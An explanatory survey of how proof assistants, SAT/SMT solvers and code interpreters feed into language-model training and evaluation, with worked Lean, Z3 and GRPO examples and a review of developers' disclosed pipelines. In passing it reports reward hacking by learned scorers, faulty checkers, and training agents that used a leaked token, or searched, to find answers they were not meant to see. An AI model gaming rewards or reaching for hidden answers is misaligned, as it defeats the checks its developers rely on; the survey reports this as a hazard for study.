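# Where formal provers, SAT/SMT solvers and code interpreters sit in the training and use of large language models

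## The engines, the training pipeline and the three places where they meet

A large language model is a neural network that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. It samples each continuation from a probability distribution, so a fluent answer can be wrong and two runs on the same question can disagree. A symbolic engine is a program that follows exact rules to check, solve or execute something. A formal prover (or proof assistant) such as Lean, Rocq or Isabelle checks mathematical proofs written as code. A SAT/SMT solver such as Z3 tries to determine whether any values satisfy a set of logical constraints. A code interpreter, usually Python's, runs a program and returns its output.

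Developers connect all these kinds of engines to language models, both during and after training. Where an engine is connected matters as much as which engine it is. Lean, for example, can score a model's attempts, sort its training examples, or respond to its queries while it works, and a wrong verdict causes different problems in each place.

### The stages of a model's life

Training starts with pre-training, in which the developer cuts a very large body of text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and adjusts the network's weights to make each actual next token more probable. Srivastava and Aggarwal (2025), in *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models*, write the objective as maximising P(x) = ∏ P(x_t | x_1, …, x_{t−1}), the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. The formula has no term for truth, so a false sum that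 appears often enough in the text also becomes probable.

This stage takes most of the computation. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pre-trained the models in *Olmo 3* on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence pre-trained the largest of the six models in *K2-Horizon* (2026) on 15.1 trillion. Both teams published training data and code along with the finished weights, which few developers do, so they are convenient guides to the sequence of stages.

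Mid-training comes next. The term has no standard definition, but *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) applies it to any phase between pre-training and post-training. Post-training usually means everything that fits the model to its eventual use. In mid-training the model still predicts the next token, but the text is more carefully selected, with a larger share of code, mathematics and worked instructions. Olmo 3 was mid-trained on 100 billion tokens. The K2 Team used about 1.9 trillion, and in the same phase increased the amount of text the model can take in at once from 8,000 tokens to 512,000.

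In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates demonstrations, each consisting of a task and the kind of response the developer wants. People can write these, but another model often does. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task instead of imitating demonstrations. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. One complete attempt, including any tool use, is called a rollout. At inference, the weights stay fixed and the model answers users.

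Real pipelines depart from this textbook order. The largest K2-Horizon model went through reinforcement learning first, then supervised fine-tuning to repair weaknesses found in evaluation. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. R1-Zero was trained without supervised fine-tuning, while R1 was fine-tuned on a few thousand demonstrations, then trained with reinforcement learning, then put through another round of each. Olmo 3's reasoning model has an extra step between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

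### Where an engine can enter

An engine's output can reach the model at three places along this sequence.

| Place | Stage | What passes from engine to model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning | An example, which the model learns to reproduce |
| Reward | Reinforcement learning | A score for a finished attempt |
| Tool call | Inference, and inside rollouts during reinforcement learning | A text result, which the model reads before it goes on |

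A program can either generate training examples or filter examples produced another way. *K2-Horizon* does both. For part of its web text, a program appended questions about the document, such as how many times the letter g occurs or which words appear exactly three times, and computed the answers, so they are exact. For another part, a model wrote responses to prompts with formal requirements, such as a word limit or a compulsory keyword, and code discarded every response that broke one.

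Yet the team left most of its synthetic pre-training data unchecked, neither comparing the mathematical solutions with answer keys nor running the generated programs. It argued that a solution with a wrong final answer still contains thousands of tokens of valid steps, and that strict filtering would discard these and make the data less varied. This is plausible for pre-training, where a bad token is one small error among trillions of tokens, but not for the reward, where a single score applies to the whole attempt.

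The score never appears in the text the model reads and affects the model only by changing its weights. It also comes without reasons. For example, a proof that fails in its last line and a page of nonsense can both earn 0.

In a tool call, the model writes a request in an agreed format, software outside the model recognises it and runs the engine, and the output goes into the model's context as text. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), for instance, the request is an XML-like block that names the tool and its parameters. The output might be a printed number, an error message or the single word `unsat`. The model can use, misread or ignore it, and at inference it doesn't change the model's weights.

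During reinforcement learning, the last two places overlap because a rollout may contain dozens of tool calls before the final score. The K2 Team kept them apart by masking the tokens that a tool returned. The training program updates the model only on tokens the model wrote, so the model does not learn to imitate the interpreter's replies. The same engine can also serve more than one place. Sun and Meel (2026) used symbolic solving for data, tool calls and reward in *SAT-RL*. In *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), Lean both checks synthetic examples and gives the model feedback partway through a proof.

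### Running code against tests

A code interpreter executes a program step by step and returns what the program prints, or the error that stopped it. To check the program, a developer adds tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give. In *DeepSeek-R1*, the reward for competition programming problems came from running the model's answer against such tests.

Model-written code can delete files, loop forever or access the network. Developers therefore run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can use and access. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a single cluster at DeepSeek manages hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once, from lightweight containers to full virtual machines.

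The sandbox also has to keep the answers away from the agent. *Train What You Deploy* (2026), on the training of a coding agent, describes a strict setup in which the test file is added only after the agent has finished and exited, and is removed once it has run. The K2 Team had put a GitHub access token in its sandboxes, and through an oversight the token initially gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents found solutions to their tasks.

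A small claim will show what a verdict from each engine is worth: for every integer n, the number n² + n is even. In Python one can write

```
all((n*n + n) % 2 == 0 for n in range(-1000, 1001))
```

and the interpreter returns `True`. That settles the matter for 2,001 integers. About the rest it establishes nothing, however natural the extrapolation looks. Consider a close relative, the claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime. It passes for every n from 0 to 39. At n = 40 the value is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. A suite of forty tests, and not an unreasonable one, would have approved a false statement.

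A failed test is more informative here than a passed one, because a single odd value of n² + n would refute the claim, provided the test was correct.

### Searching for a counterexample

A SAT solver takes a formula made of true-or-false variables joined by "and", "or" and "not", and determines whether some assignment of values makes it true. Trying every assignment is hopeless, since a hundred variables allow 2¹⁰⁰. Modern solvers guess values one variable at a time and work out what each guess forces. When they reach a contradiction, they identify the guesses that caused it, record that combination as a new constraint, then back up and continue. The new constraint lets them skip many other assignments that would fail for the same reason.

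SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) extends SAT with theories, which are sets of rules for domains such as integers, real numbers, arrays or the fixed-width binary numbers of computer hardware (bit-vectors). Z3's default engine couples the search just described to a solver for each theory. The search treats "x > 3" and "x < 2" as two true-or-false unknowns and may try setting both to true. The arithmetic solver then detects that no number satisfies both, and the search excludes that combination. A SAT solver can do almost all the work on bit-vector problems, because a 64-bit number is just 64 true-or-false variables. *Navigating the Universe of Z3 Theory Solvers* mentions a dedicated core for such problems that uses nearly up-to-date SAT techniques.

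A solver looks for solutions, so to prove a claim one asks it for a counterexample and hopes that there is none. For n² + n the request to Z3 is short:

```
(declare-const n (_ BitVec 64))
(assert (= ((_ extract 0 0) (bvadd (bvmul n n) n)) #b1))
(check-sat)
```

The first line declares n as a 64-bit number. The second requires the last binary digit of n² + n to be 1, so that the result is odd. Z3 returns `unsat`, which means no such n exists. This covers all 2⁶⁴ values, about 18 billion billion, and Z3 does not need to check them one at a time. If the last binary digit of n is b, the last digit of n² is b times b, which equals b. Adding b to b leaves 0 in the last place whether b is 0 or 1, so the requirement reduces to 0 = 1. If there had been a counterexample, Z3 would have returned `sat` and could have produced that n.

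64-bit numbers may not have been the right subject because, unlike integers, they wrap round when a result grows too large. This is harmless for evenness, since wrapping subtracts a multiple of 2⁶⁴, which is even. But "n² + n is never negative" holds for every integer and fails for signed 64-bit numbers, because at n = 3,037,000,500 the sum overflows and comes out negative. Someone who encodes a claim about integers in machine words can therefore get an answer that is correct for machine words but may be wrong for integers.

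One remedy is to declare n as an unbounded integer, which Z3 allows. But the formula multiplies an unknown by itself, so it then falls in nonlinear integer arithmetic, which the Z3 developers list as undecidable. This means no program can return a correct yes or no for every formula in that class. Z3 may therefore return `unknown` or run without stopping. Many individual formulas in the class are easy, though, so Z3 might still solve this one. If it returns `unknown`, that is not evidence for or against a counterexample.

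### Checking a proof

A proof assistant leaves the finding of the argument to somebody else, or to a separate part of its own software. In Lean, with its mathematical library Mathlib, the evenness claim and a proof of it look like this:

```
theorem sq_add_even (n : ℤ) : Even (n ^ 2 + n) := by
  have h : n ^ 2 + n = n * (n + 1) := by ring
  rw [h]
  exact Int.even_mul_succ_self n
```

The first line states the theorem, with ℤ standing for the integers. The rest rewrites n² + n as n(n + 1) and then cites a library theorem that the product of two consecutive integers is even. Commands such as `ring` and `rw` are tactics, small programs that do the tedious reasoning. Some are complex, and any of them may contain bugs.

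Faulty tactics do limited harm. Each tactic has to output a proof term, a complete record of the logical steps in Lean's core language. A small separate program, the kernel, checks that term and, according to the Lean manual, does nothing else. The kernel rejects faulty terms whether they come from a tactic, a person or a language model. Provers are attractive for machine learning mainly because acceptance depends only on the kernel, so the proof writer can be unreliable.

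Once the kernel accepts the proof, the claim holds for every integer. Three things can still go wrong. The most important is that the formal statement may not mean what its source meant. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and the kernel checks only the former. Suppose that a program for autoformalisation, the machine translation of ordinary mathematics into a formal language, had written ℕ (the natural numbers) where the source had integers. The proof would go through just as easily, but it would not cover the negative integers. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *From Solvers to Research*, also stress that a translation can compile, and even be provable, while changing the meaning of its source.

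A proof also depends on axioms, which are statements assumed without proof. Lean lets a user write `sorry` in place of a missing proof and treats the gap as an axiom, so a theorem that relies on an unfinished lemma can look proved in the editor. The command `#print axioms` exposes such gaps by listing the axioms a theorem depends on. Ordinary proofs should list nothing beyond three standard axioms. The kernel can also have bugs. Several independent kernels for Lean exist, partly because a disagreement between two of them exposes a bug that running either one alone would not.

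The manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same category as malicious ones, for which the everyday checks are not enough. For high-risk cases it recommends the tool comparator, which builds the submitted proof inside a sandbox, replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and checks that the theorem it proves matches a trusted copy of the statement.

Rejection establishes much less than acceptance. If the kernel rejects a proof about n² + n, the error is in that proof and has no bearing on whether the theorem is true. Refuting a claim in Lean requires proving its negation.

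### Soundness and completeness

Logicians call a procedure sound if it never certifies a false claim, and complete if it certifies every true claim in its domain, given enough time and memory.

Z3 is meant to be both sound and complete on 64-bit numbers. On nonlinear integer arithmetic it can be sound but cannot be complete, which is why it can return `unknown`. Lean is sound if its logic is consistent and its kernel is correct. No engineering can make it complete, because Gödel showed that any consistent theory that has effectively listable axioms and is strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some statements undecided. In practice this is seldom the obstacle, and far more often a proof exists but nobody has found it.

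Passing a finite set of tests is unsound as certification for all inputs, because an incorrect program can pass, as the prime-number example showed. It is complete in a sense, because a correct program never fails a correct test. Solvers and provers tend to err in the opposite direction, by leaving correct work uncertified.

These are properties of the engine, but a training run uses a checker, the whole program that turns an engine's output into accept or reject. A checker can add its own errors, both rejecting correct work and accepting bad work. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a checker that compares answers as strings and so may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Even a sound kernel passes worthless proofs if the specification (the formal statement or test suite that the work has to meet) is wrong.

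### From verdict to weight update

Before engines took over part of the scoring, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare answers and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. *DeepSeek-V4* notes that these human labels are costly. Learned scorers can also be fooled. DeepSeek did not use neural reward models for reasoning tasks in *DeepSeek-R1* because it had found them prone to reward hacking, where the measured reward rises without the intended task being done. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) later found that model-based checkers that write out their judgement are fooled by simple patterns in the answer.

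The alternative is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, a term that Gupta and Joshi trace to a post-training recipe called Tülu 3. In its basic form the reward for attempt i is

r_i = 1 if the checker accepts, and 0 otherwise.

Engines have more than two possible outcomes, so the training team has to decide how to score those that are neither a pass nor a fail. If a solver's `unknown` or a prover's time-out scores 0, the model loses reward for attempts that may have been correct. Such a run can also include rewards that are not binary or do not come from an engine. The K2 Team graded some tasks on a continuous scale and used a language model as judge for much of its mathematics and science.

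Most open work then converts rewards into updates with group relative policy optimisation, GRPO. The model makes a group of attempts at the same problem (16 in *DeepSeek-R1*), and each attempt receives an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation,

with mean and standard deviation taken over the rewards in the group. Take 8 attempts of which 2 pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), about 0.433. Each passing attempt gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433, about −0.58. The eight advantages sum to zero. In the update, every token that the model wrote in an attempt carries that attempt's advantage, so tokens in the two successes become more probable and tokens in the six failures less so. DeepSeek's version also limits how strongly one update can act, and penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model.

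Dividing by the spread gives rare successes more weight. If only 1 of the 8 attempts passes, its advantage is about +2.65. If 7 pass, each gets only +0.38, and the one failure gets −2.65. This is useful on hard problems when the checker is right, but it also reinforces any wrong attempt the checker accepts. If the checker in the first example mistakenly accepts one of the six failures, that attempt's advantage rises from −0.58 to +1.29, the same as the two correct attempts now receive.

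If all attempts in a group pass, or all fail, the standard deviation of their scores is zero and the group provides no training signal, so the K2 Team discards it. The team also discards a group if a sandbox crashes during any of its attempts. Scoring the crash as 0 would penalize the model for a sandbox fault. Dropping only the crashed attempt would skew the group's average, because crashes are more common in long, tool-heavy attempts.

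## What developers disclose about their own pipelines

Most of what outsiders know about the training of large models comes from the developers. A technical report explains to other researchers how a developer built and tested a model. A model card, or the longer system card, describes the finished model to its users, usually with more about permitted uses and less about training.

DeepSeek published both a technical report and a model card for V4, which it released in April 2026. The technical report, *DeepSeek-V4*, has sections on reinforcement learning, checkers and sandboxes. The model card (DeepSeek, 2026) covers post-training in one paragraph, about question-and-answer pairs that its researchers construct by hand or automatically, and does not mention that V4's training involved running code. The absence of an engine from a model card is therefore weak evidence that the developer did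 not use one.

Even the longer documents mostly show only that an engine was used. To measure its contribution, a developer would have to train a second model the same way without the engine, which is expensive at full scale. For *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek used standard post-training algorithms and focused on producing tasks and environments that programs can check. It attributes essentially all the gains it observed to the scale, diversity and verifiability of this material. That may be right, but its training curves only show benchmark scores rising with more reinforcement learning, so they can't separate the effect of verifiability from the effects of scale and diversity.

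### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

For V4, DeepSeek trained a separate specialist model for each domain, such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks or instruction following. It first trained each specialist with supervised fine-tuning on examples from the domain, then with reinforcement learning using GRPO. It also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, each with its own length penalty and context window.

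DeepSeek scored attempts with rule-based checkers or test cases when a program could judge them, and with a generative reward model otherwise. A generative reward model is a language model that follows a rubric and reasons in text about an attempt before grading it, whereas older reward models only output a number. For V4, the model being trained also does the grading, and DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to its grading as well. The company reports that this took only a small set of human annotations and made the scoring highly robust. A model that grades its own attempts might still miss the kinds of errors it makes, which is one reason to keep using programs for the tasks they can score. In its account of the specialists, DeepSeek does not report how many tasks it scored with each method.

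DeepSeek then merged more than ten specialists into one model by on-policy distillation. The new model, the student, writes its own answers, and at each token the training program compares the student's probabilities with those of the relevant specialist. The quantity to minimise is

L(θ) = Σ w_i · D_KL(π_θ ‖ π_Ei),

where π_θ is the student's distribution over next tokens, π_Ei is that of specialist i, and w_i is the specialist's weight. The divergence D_KL is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as they separate.

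Suppose the student is partway through a proof about n² + n and gives the next word "odd" a probability of 0.6 and "even" 0.3, while the mathematics specialist gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A simple version of the method takes the specialist's probability for the word the student wrote, divides it by the student's, and uses the logarithm of the result as the word's score. If the student wrote "odd", the score is ln(0.1/0.6), about −1.79, and training makes the word less probable. "Even" would score ln(0.8/0.3), about +0.98. NVIDIA uses this version in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). DeepSeek found such estimates noisy, so it compares the two models' probabilities across the whole vocabulary, more than 100,000 tokens, at every position.

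In V4, this distillation stage entirely replaced the mixed reinforcement learning used for the previous model, V3.2. The distillation objective contains no verdict from an engine. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes NVIDIA's version as working with "no verifier and no sampling from the teacher". The tests changed the specialists' weights, and the student learns the resulting habits from the specialists. If a faulty checker gave the coding specialist a bad habit, nothing in the distillation objective would detect it. DeepSeek distilled more than 40 teachers for V4.1-Flash.

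### DeepSeek's evaluation in Lean

DeepSeek discloses more about Lean's role in testing V4 than in training it. In the formal-mathematics evaluation, V4 could call the Lean compiler and a search engine for Lean tactics up to 500 times. DeepSeek counted a proof as correct only if comparator, the strict checker described earlier, accepted it.

It ran the evaluation in two ways. The lighter one used a fixed random sample of 200 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of formalised problems from the Putnam competition for North American undergraduates. The measure was Pass@8, which counts a problem as solved if any of the model's eight attempts succeeds.

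In the heavier pipeline, V4 first writes candidate solutions in ordinary mathematical prose and keeps those that pass its own checks. A formal agent then uses these solutions as guidance while it tries to prove the corresponding Lean statement. Comparator still determines whether the resulting proof is accepted. The pipeline scored 120 out of 120 on the 2025 Putnam.

The perfect score is good evidence that V4 can work with Lean, though it covers only twelve problems, worth ten points each, and was earned by the whole pipeline rather than V4 alone. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek used Lean to score V4's outputs during training. DeepSeek does not name Lean among the checkers in its post-training section. V4 may have learned Lean from public code in its pre-training text, or DeepSeek may have trained a specialist model on Lean proofs without mentioning it. The September report on V4.1-Flash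 doesn't resolve the question, because its post-training benchmarks include no formal mathematics.

### Leanstral 1.5

The French company Mistral AI describes its use of Lean in training more clearly. *Leanstral 1.5*, released in July 2026, is a model for writing Lean proofs, with 119 billion parameters, 6 billion of them active. After mid-training and supervised fine-tuning, Mistral trained it in two environments with CISPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm.

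In one of Mistral's two environments, the model gets a theorem statement and has to prove or disprove it. It submits a proof, reads the Lean compiler's response and revises until the proof compiles or the budget runs out. In the other, it edits files and runs shell commands. It can also query the Lean language server, a program that reports errors, types and the goals still to prove. The tasks include completing unfinished proofs in a repository, and some run so long that the model has to condense its context repeatedly. At the end, Mistral judges the work with its own version of SafeVerify, a tool that checks finished proofs against a list of target theorems.

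*AIProver* (2026), which summarises Leanstral's recipe, adds that a proof earns no reward if it relies on `sorry` or on non-standard axioms. In one environment, the model also earns a partial reward for including a reasoning block in its answer, regardless of whether the proof is correct. According to the same summary, training took place inside Mistral Vibe, the company's coding agent. Mistral recommends that users run Leanstral in Vibe too, so the model has much the same tools in use as in training.

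DeepSeek instead trained V4.1-Flash across several agent programs, including several versions of Anthropic's Claude Code. It tested the model in eight configurations from six families and found that its skills transferred well. Mistral's announcement doesn't compare Leanstral with a version trained in another environment, so the benefit of training a model in the environment where it will be used remains unmeasured.

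Leanstral's results depend heavily on how long it may work. These are its Pass@8 results on all 672 problems in PutnamBench:

| Token budget per attempt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 50,000 | 44 |
| 200,000 | 244 |
| 1 million | 493 |
| 4 million | 587 |

When the token budget rose from 1 million to 4 million, the last fourfold increase, the model solved 94 more problems, compared with 200 more after the first. But only 179 problems were still unsolved at 1 million tokens, and the model solved just over half of them with the larger budget, so it was still benefiting from more tokens. With eight attempts at 4 million tokens each, the model can use 32 million tokens on a problem it fails to solve. A larger budget allows both more reasoning and more calls to Lean, and the curve doesn't show which of them helped.

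Mistral AI puts Leanstral's cost at about $4 per problem. It estimates $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5 at its high setting, which solved seven fewer problems. Some provers rank higher than Leanstral, but Mistral says they either receive proof guidance in ordinary language or cost far more to run.

Mistral also used Leanstral to look for bugs in 57 software repositories. A translator turned Rust code into Lean, and Leanstral inferred what each piece of code was meant to do and wrote that as properties to prove. If four attempts at a proof failed, it tried four times to prove the opposite. The process flagged 47 violated properties, of which 11 pointed to genuine bugs, five of them previously unreported. One was an overflow at the largest 64-bit number. The other 36 flags show how much the results depend on the specification, because a model that guesses the programmer's intention wrongly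 can correctly prove that the code violates a property nobody wanted.

### Lean and solvers in general-purpose models

Developers of general-purpose models say much less about provers. The most complete list of checkers comes from Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues (2026), in *Apriel-Reasoner*, who trained a model with 15 billion parameters at the software company ServiceNow. Their reinforcement learning covered five domains:

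| Domain | Share of rollouts | How a program scores an attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 40% | Compares the final answer with a key |
| Code | 25% | Runs the program against tests in a sandbox |
| Logic puzzles | 15% | Applies a checker written for the type of puzzle |
| Instruction following | 10% | Counts the share of constraints met |
| Function calling | 10% | Matches the function name and checks the arguments |

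All five are programs, but only the second has to run code the model wrote. The description mentions no formal prover or constraint solver, though some puzzle checkers may use a constraint solver internally.

NVIDIA publishes equally long lists of training environments for its Nemotron models. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on many kinds of task in a single run, from mathematics and competitive coding to search and chat. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* reports that, with so many environments, each domain contributed too few examples to a batch, so NVIDIA added more than ten specialist teachers and distilled them into the main model. The environments listed for the joint run include terminal use, software engineering, mathematics, code and structured output, but neither formal proof nor constraint solving. A broad label such as "math" could include some Lean tasks, so the list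 suggests but does not establish that formal proof was absent.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* gives the exact mixture for NVIDIA's reasoning teacher as 90% science, 5% mathematics and 5% competitive programming. NVIDIA calls this part of the pipeline reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, but only the programming problems got their reward from running code. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, helped to score the mathematics and science answers, which made up 95% of the examples. NVIDIA relied more on code execution in other parts of the project. It trained a separate agentic teacher entirely on terminal, software and search tasks in working environments. The earlier joint run also included 2,847 olympiad programming problems, for which a program compiled the model's C++ and gave a reward of 1 for full marks and 0 otherwise.

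NVIDIA also used language models instead of Lean to judge proofs. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes how it trained a Nemotron model to write olympiad proofs in ordinary mathematical language. The training set was 9,597 problems that the model had solved in one to three of four attempts, as judged by a DeepSeek model. The rewards follow those of DeepSeekMath-V2, in which a language model grades the proof. This avoids translating each problem faithfully into Lean, but loses the Lean kernel's guarantee that an accepted proof is correct.

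No developer of these general-purpose models names Lean or a SAT/SMT solver as a source of reward. The models disclosed as trained with Lean are dedicated provers, such as Leanstral and LongCat-Flash-Prover. Developers have disclosed less about several other widely used models. Pardinas and colleagues list Qwen-3.5, GLM and Kimi K2 among the open-weight models trained with verifiable rewards in many domains, and note that developers often do not fully disclose the recipes or the mixture of domains.

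These gaps in disclosure carry over from one model to the next. For the supervised fine-tuning of Nemotron 3.5 Super, NVIDIA used Kimi K3 to write the mathematics and science solutions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro to write the proofs, and GLM-5.2 to write the competitive programming solutions. Any provers, solvers or interpreters that shaped those three models also influenced Nemotron indirectly, and NVIDIA could not document that influence.

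NVIDIA discloses more about engines in its training data. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra* it built about 100,000 examples of code for its graphics chips. Language models wrote several candidates for each task. An automated pipeline compiled them, tested their numerical output and timed them, then discarded the faulty ones and kept the fastest of the rest. The fine-tuning data also includes 1.8 million mathematics examples with tool calls and 1.3 million programming examples that call Python. In both sets, the training text includes what the tool returned, whether or not any engine checked the final answer.

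DeepSeek uses engines even earlier, to help decide which tasks the model will practise on. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a task as having three parts, a problem, an environment and a verification system, and says models do most of the assembly. For coding tasks, one agent checks whether a software project can run in a container and whether a program could verify changes to it. If so, the agent plans a task with two groups of checks. One group should fail at first and pass once the work is done, while the other should pass throughout. A second agent prepares the container, writes the test code and removes traces of the solution. Other agents then attempt the task, another inspects the results for errors and loopholes, and a repair agent fixes what it finds. Because the first step excludes projects whose changes no program can verify, the model gets no practice on them in this pipeline.

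### The cost of running engines

Checking an answer against a key takes almost no computing power, but an agent that edits a repository needs something close to its own computer, with the right software installed, for the whole attempt.

DeepSeek's DSec platform offers four kinds of execution environment through one Python library, and researchers can switch between them by changing a parameter. Short jobs, such as compiling a program or judging a contest solution, go to containers that are already running. Most software engineering happens in ordinary containers, which start quickly but share an operating-system kernel. Tasks that need stronger isolation run in a microVM, a small virtual machine with its own kernel. A full virtual machine can run a different operating system, such as Android.

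*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes one unit of this platform, which has nearly 160 machines with a total of 30,000 processor cores. On a typical day it serves about 3 million sandboxes, with a peak of around 380,000 at once, or roughly 13 per core. One training job may request 32,000 sandboxes at short notice. DeepSeek reports that V4.1 raised total demand to millions of sandboxes at once.

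So many sandboxes fit on a core because they are mostly idle. About 90% of them used no more than 5% of the processor time requested for them, since they wait while the language model writes its next command. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), by engineers at Amazon, reports the same pattern. It covers 122 training runs for coding agents, which used 3.1 million sandboxes in two weeks. In the sampled runs, a sandbox spent 74% to 91% of its lifetime waiting for the model. *LEGO-RL* (2026), which describes another training system for coding agents, also attributes most of the time per attempt to the agent's work. Setup and verification took little time on average but were occasionally very slow.

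An idle sandbox still holds memory, because it has to preserve the agent's files and running programs. One type of machine at Amazon had enough processors for 46 sandboxes but enough memory for only 21. Yan and colleagues still reserve the full amount of memory for every sandbox. DeepSeek allocates more memory than its machines have and reclaims what sandboxes aren't using, which is cheaper but takes more engineering.

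The tasks also need a lot of storage, since each may require its own repository and software versions. Huang and colleagues counted over 130 terabytes of these files in use in one week. Programs in the sampled containers read only 4% to 13% of the data in their images, so DeepSeek fetches data when a program first needs it. In a test with 8,192 containers, fetching data this way finished the work in about 35 minutes, compared with more than an hour when every machine copied complete images first.

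DeepSeek's scheduler can stop a training job at any time to free its GPUs for more urgent work, even while thousands of agents are halfway through their tasks. To handle these interruptions, the system in *DeepSeek-V4* kept a log of every command and its result. When the job resumed, DSec returned the recorded results of finished commands instead of running them again, since rerunning a command that adds a line to a file, for example, would add the line twice. Researchers could also use the log to trace what had caused a change or to replay a whole session. From V4.1 on, DeepSeek runs the agents outside the GPU job, so their state survives an interruption and recovery needs no replay.

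Restarting the unfinished answers from scratch would have produced too many short answers, because short answers are more likely to finish before an interruption. The model would then have learned to write briefly.

Differences in speed between domains can distort training in the same way. In the first batch of results for Apriel-Reasoner, function calling made up 20.5% of finished attempts, against a target of 10%, and logic puzzles 5.7%, against 15%. Pardinas and colleagues corrected this by adjusting how often the system draws a new task from each domain. With w_d for the target share of domain d and n_d/N for its share of finished attempts so far, they compute

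α_d = w_d / (n_d/N), limited to the range 0.1 to 10,

and draw domain d with probability proportional to w_d · α_d. With the shares above, the factor is about 0.49 for function calling and 2.6 for logic puzzles. After 683,000 attempts the shares were within 0.03 percentage points of their targets on average. That took about 36 hours on 64 of NVIDIA's H100 processors, half of which generated attempts while the other half updated the model. Long agent tasks need far more time per attempt. NVIDIA allowed its agentic teacher up to two hours for each, with 1,024 attempts in a batch, so a single update could take as much as 2,048 sandbox-hours.

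Developers also work to make verdicts consistent. Yan and colleagues ran 500 supposedly correct reference solutions under different conditions. Fifteen received different verdicts, eleven of them when the sandbox had no outside network access. During training, the same code could therefore earn a reward of 1 on one cluster and 0 on another. Before a run, the team now checks that each task's reference solution passes and that an empty solution fails. Two tasks failed this check because the empty solution passed.

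Developers also treat crashes differently. The K2 Team discards the whole group after a crash, while DeepSeek counts the crash as a failure if the agent caused it, which makes sense if the developer can tell what caused the crash. Huang and colleagues describe agents breaking things both by accident and while looking for answers they were not supposed to have, and they limit what agents can read and which outside services they can reach. Before the agent starts, NVIDIA rewrites each repository to remove the later commits that contain the solution.

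### Disclosed pipelines compared

The table covers models whose developers have published an account of their training. All are open models, so readers cannot infer from it how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google train their closed ones. "Not disclosed" means the developer named no engine in its account of that stage.

| Model | Training data | Reward | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-V4* | Not disclosed for fine-tuning | Test cases and rule-based checkers; a model grades the rest. Lean: not disclosed | Lean compiler in the formal evaluation; shell and Python in others |
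| *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* | Code execution validates coding tasks; fine-tuning examples: not disclosed | A verification system for each task, with test code for coding. Lean: not disclosed | Sandboxed commands, in training and evaluation |
| Leanstral 1.5 (Mistral AI) | Not disclosed | Lean compiler; SafeVerify | Lean compiler, Lean language server, shell |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | Compiler and numerical tests filter chip code; records of Python calls | Hidden tests for software tasks. Lean: not disclosed | Terminal and code tools |
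| Nemotron 3.5 Super (*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*) | Records of tool use, some filtered by whether the code ran | Compiled programs against tests; a model judges mathematics and science for the reasoning teacher. Lean: not disclosed | Sandboxed terminal and software tasks |
| Apriel-Reasoner (Pardinas and colleagues) | Documented separately, with the base model | Sandboxed tests for code; simpler programs for the other four domains | Single function calls, scored by matching |
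| K2-Horizon | Programs compute some answers and filter some responses | Programs for some tasks; a model judges much of the mathematics and science | Tools in sandboxes during rollouts |

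## Experiments with proof checkers, solvers and program tests as the reward

Developers seldom measure how much an engine contributes, but researchers with smaller models can afford to train several copies of one model with different rewards and compare them. Most of these experiments use open models with 1.7 to 35 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier systems. The best-known experiment, AlphaProof, also used a small network, but Google DeepMind trained it at a scale no university could match.

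### AlphaProof

AlphaProof finds proofs in Lean. Google DeepMind announced it in July 2024 in *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* and published the method in *Nature* in November 2025 as *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning*.

The system is built around a proof network with 3 billion parameters. The network takes a proof state (the goals still open in an unfinished proof) as input and outputs a probability for each possible next tactic and an estimate of how much work remains. According to Chen and Jiang's *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), DeepMind first trained the network to predict text, using hundreds of billions of tokens of code and mathematics, and then to imitate human provers, using pairs of proof state and next tactic from libraries such as Mathlib.

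Reinforcement learning requires far more problems than people have written in Lean. DeepMind therefore fine-tuned a Gemini model to translate about a million ordinary-language problems into Lean, which produced about 80 million formal statements. On a representative set of olympiad problems, the model translated 60% correctly on the first try. A mistranslated problem is still a mathematical statement to prove or disprove, so it can be used to train the network.

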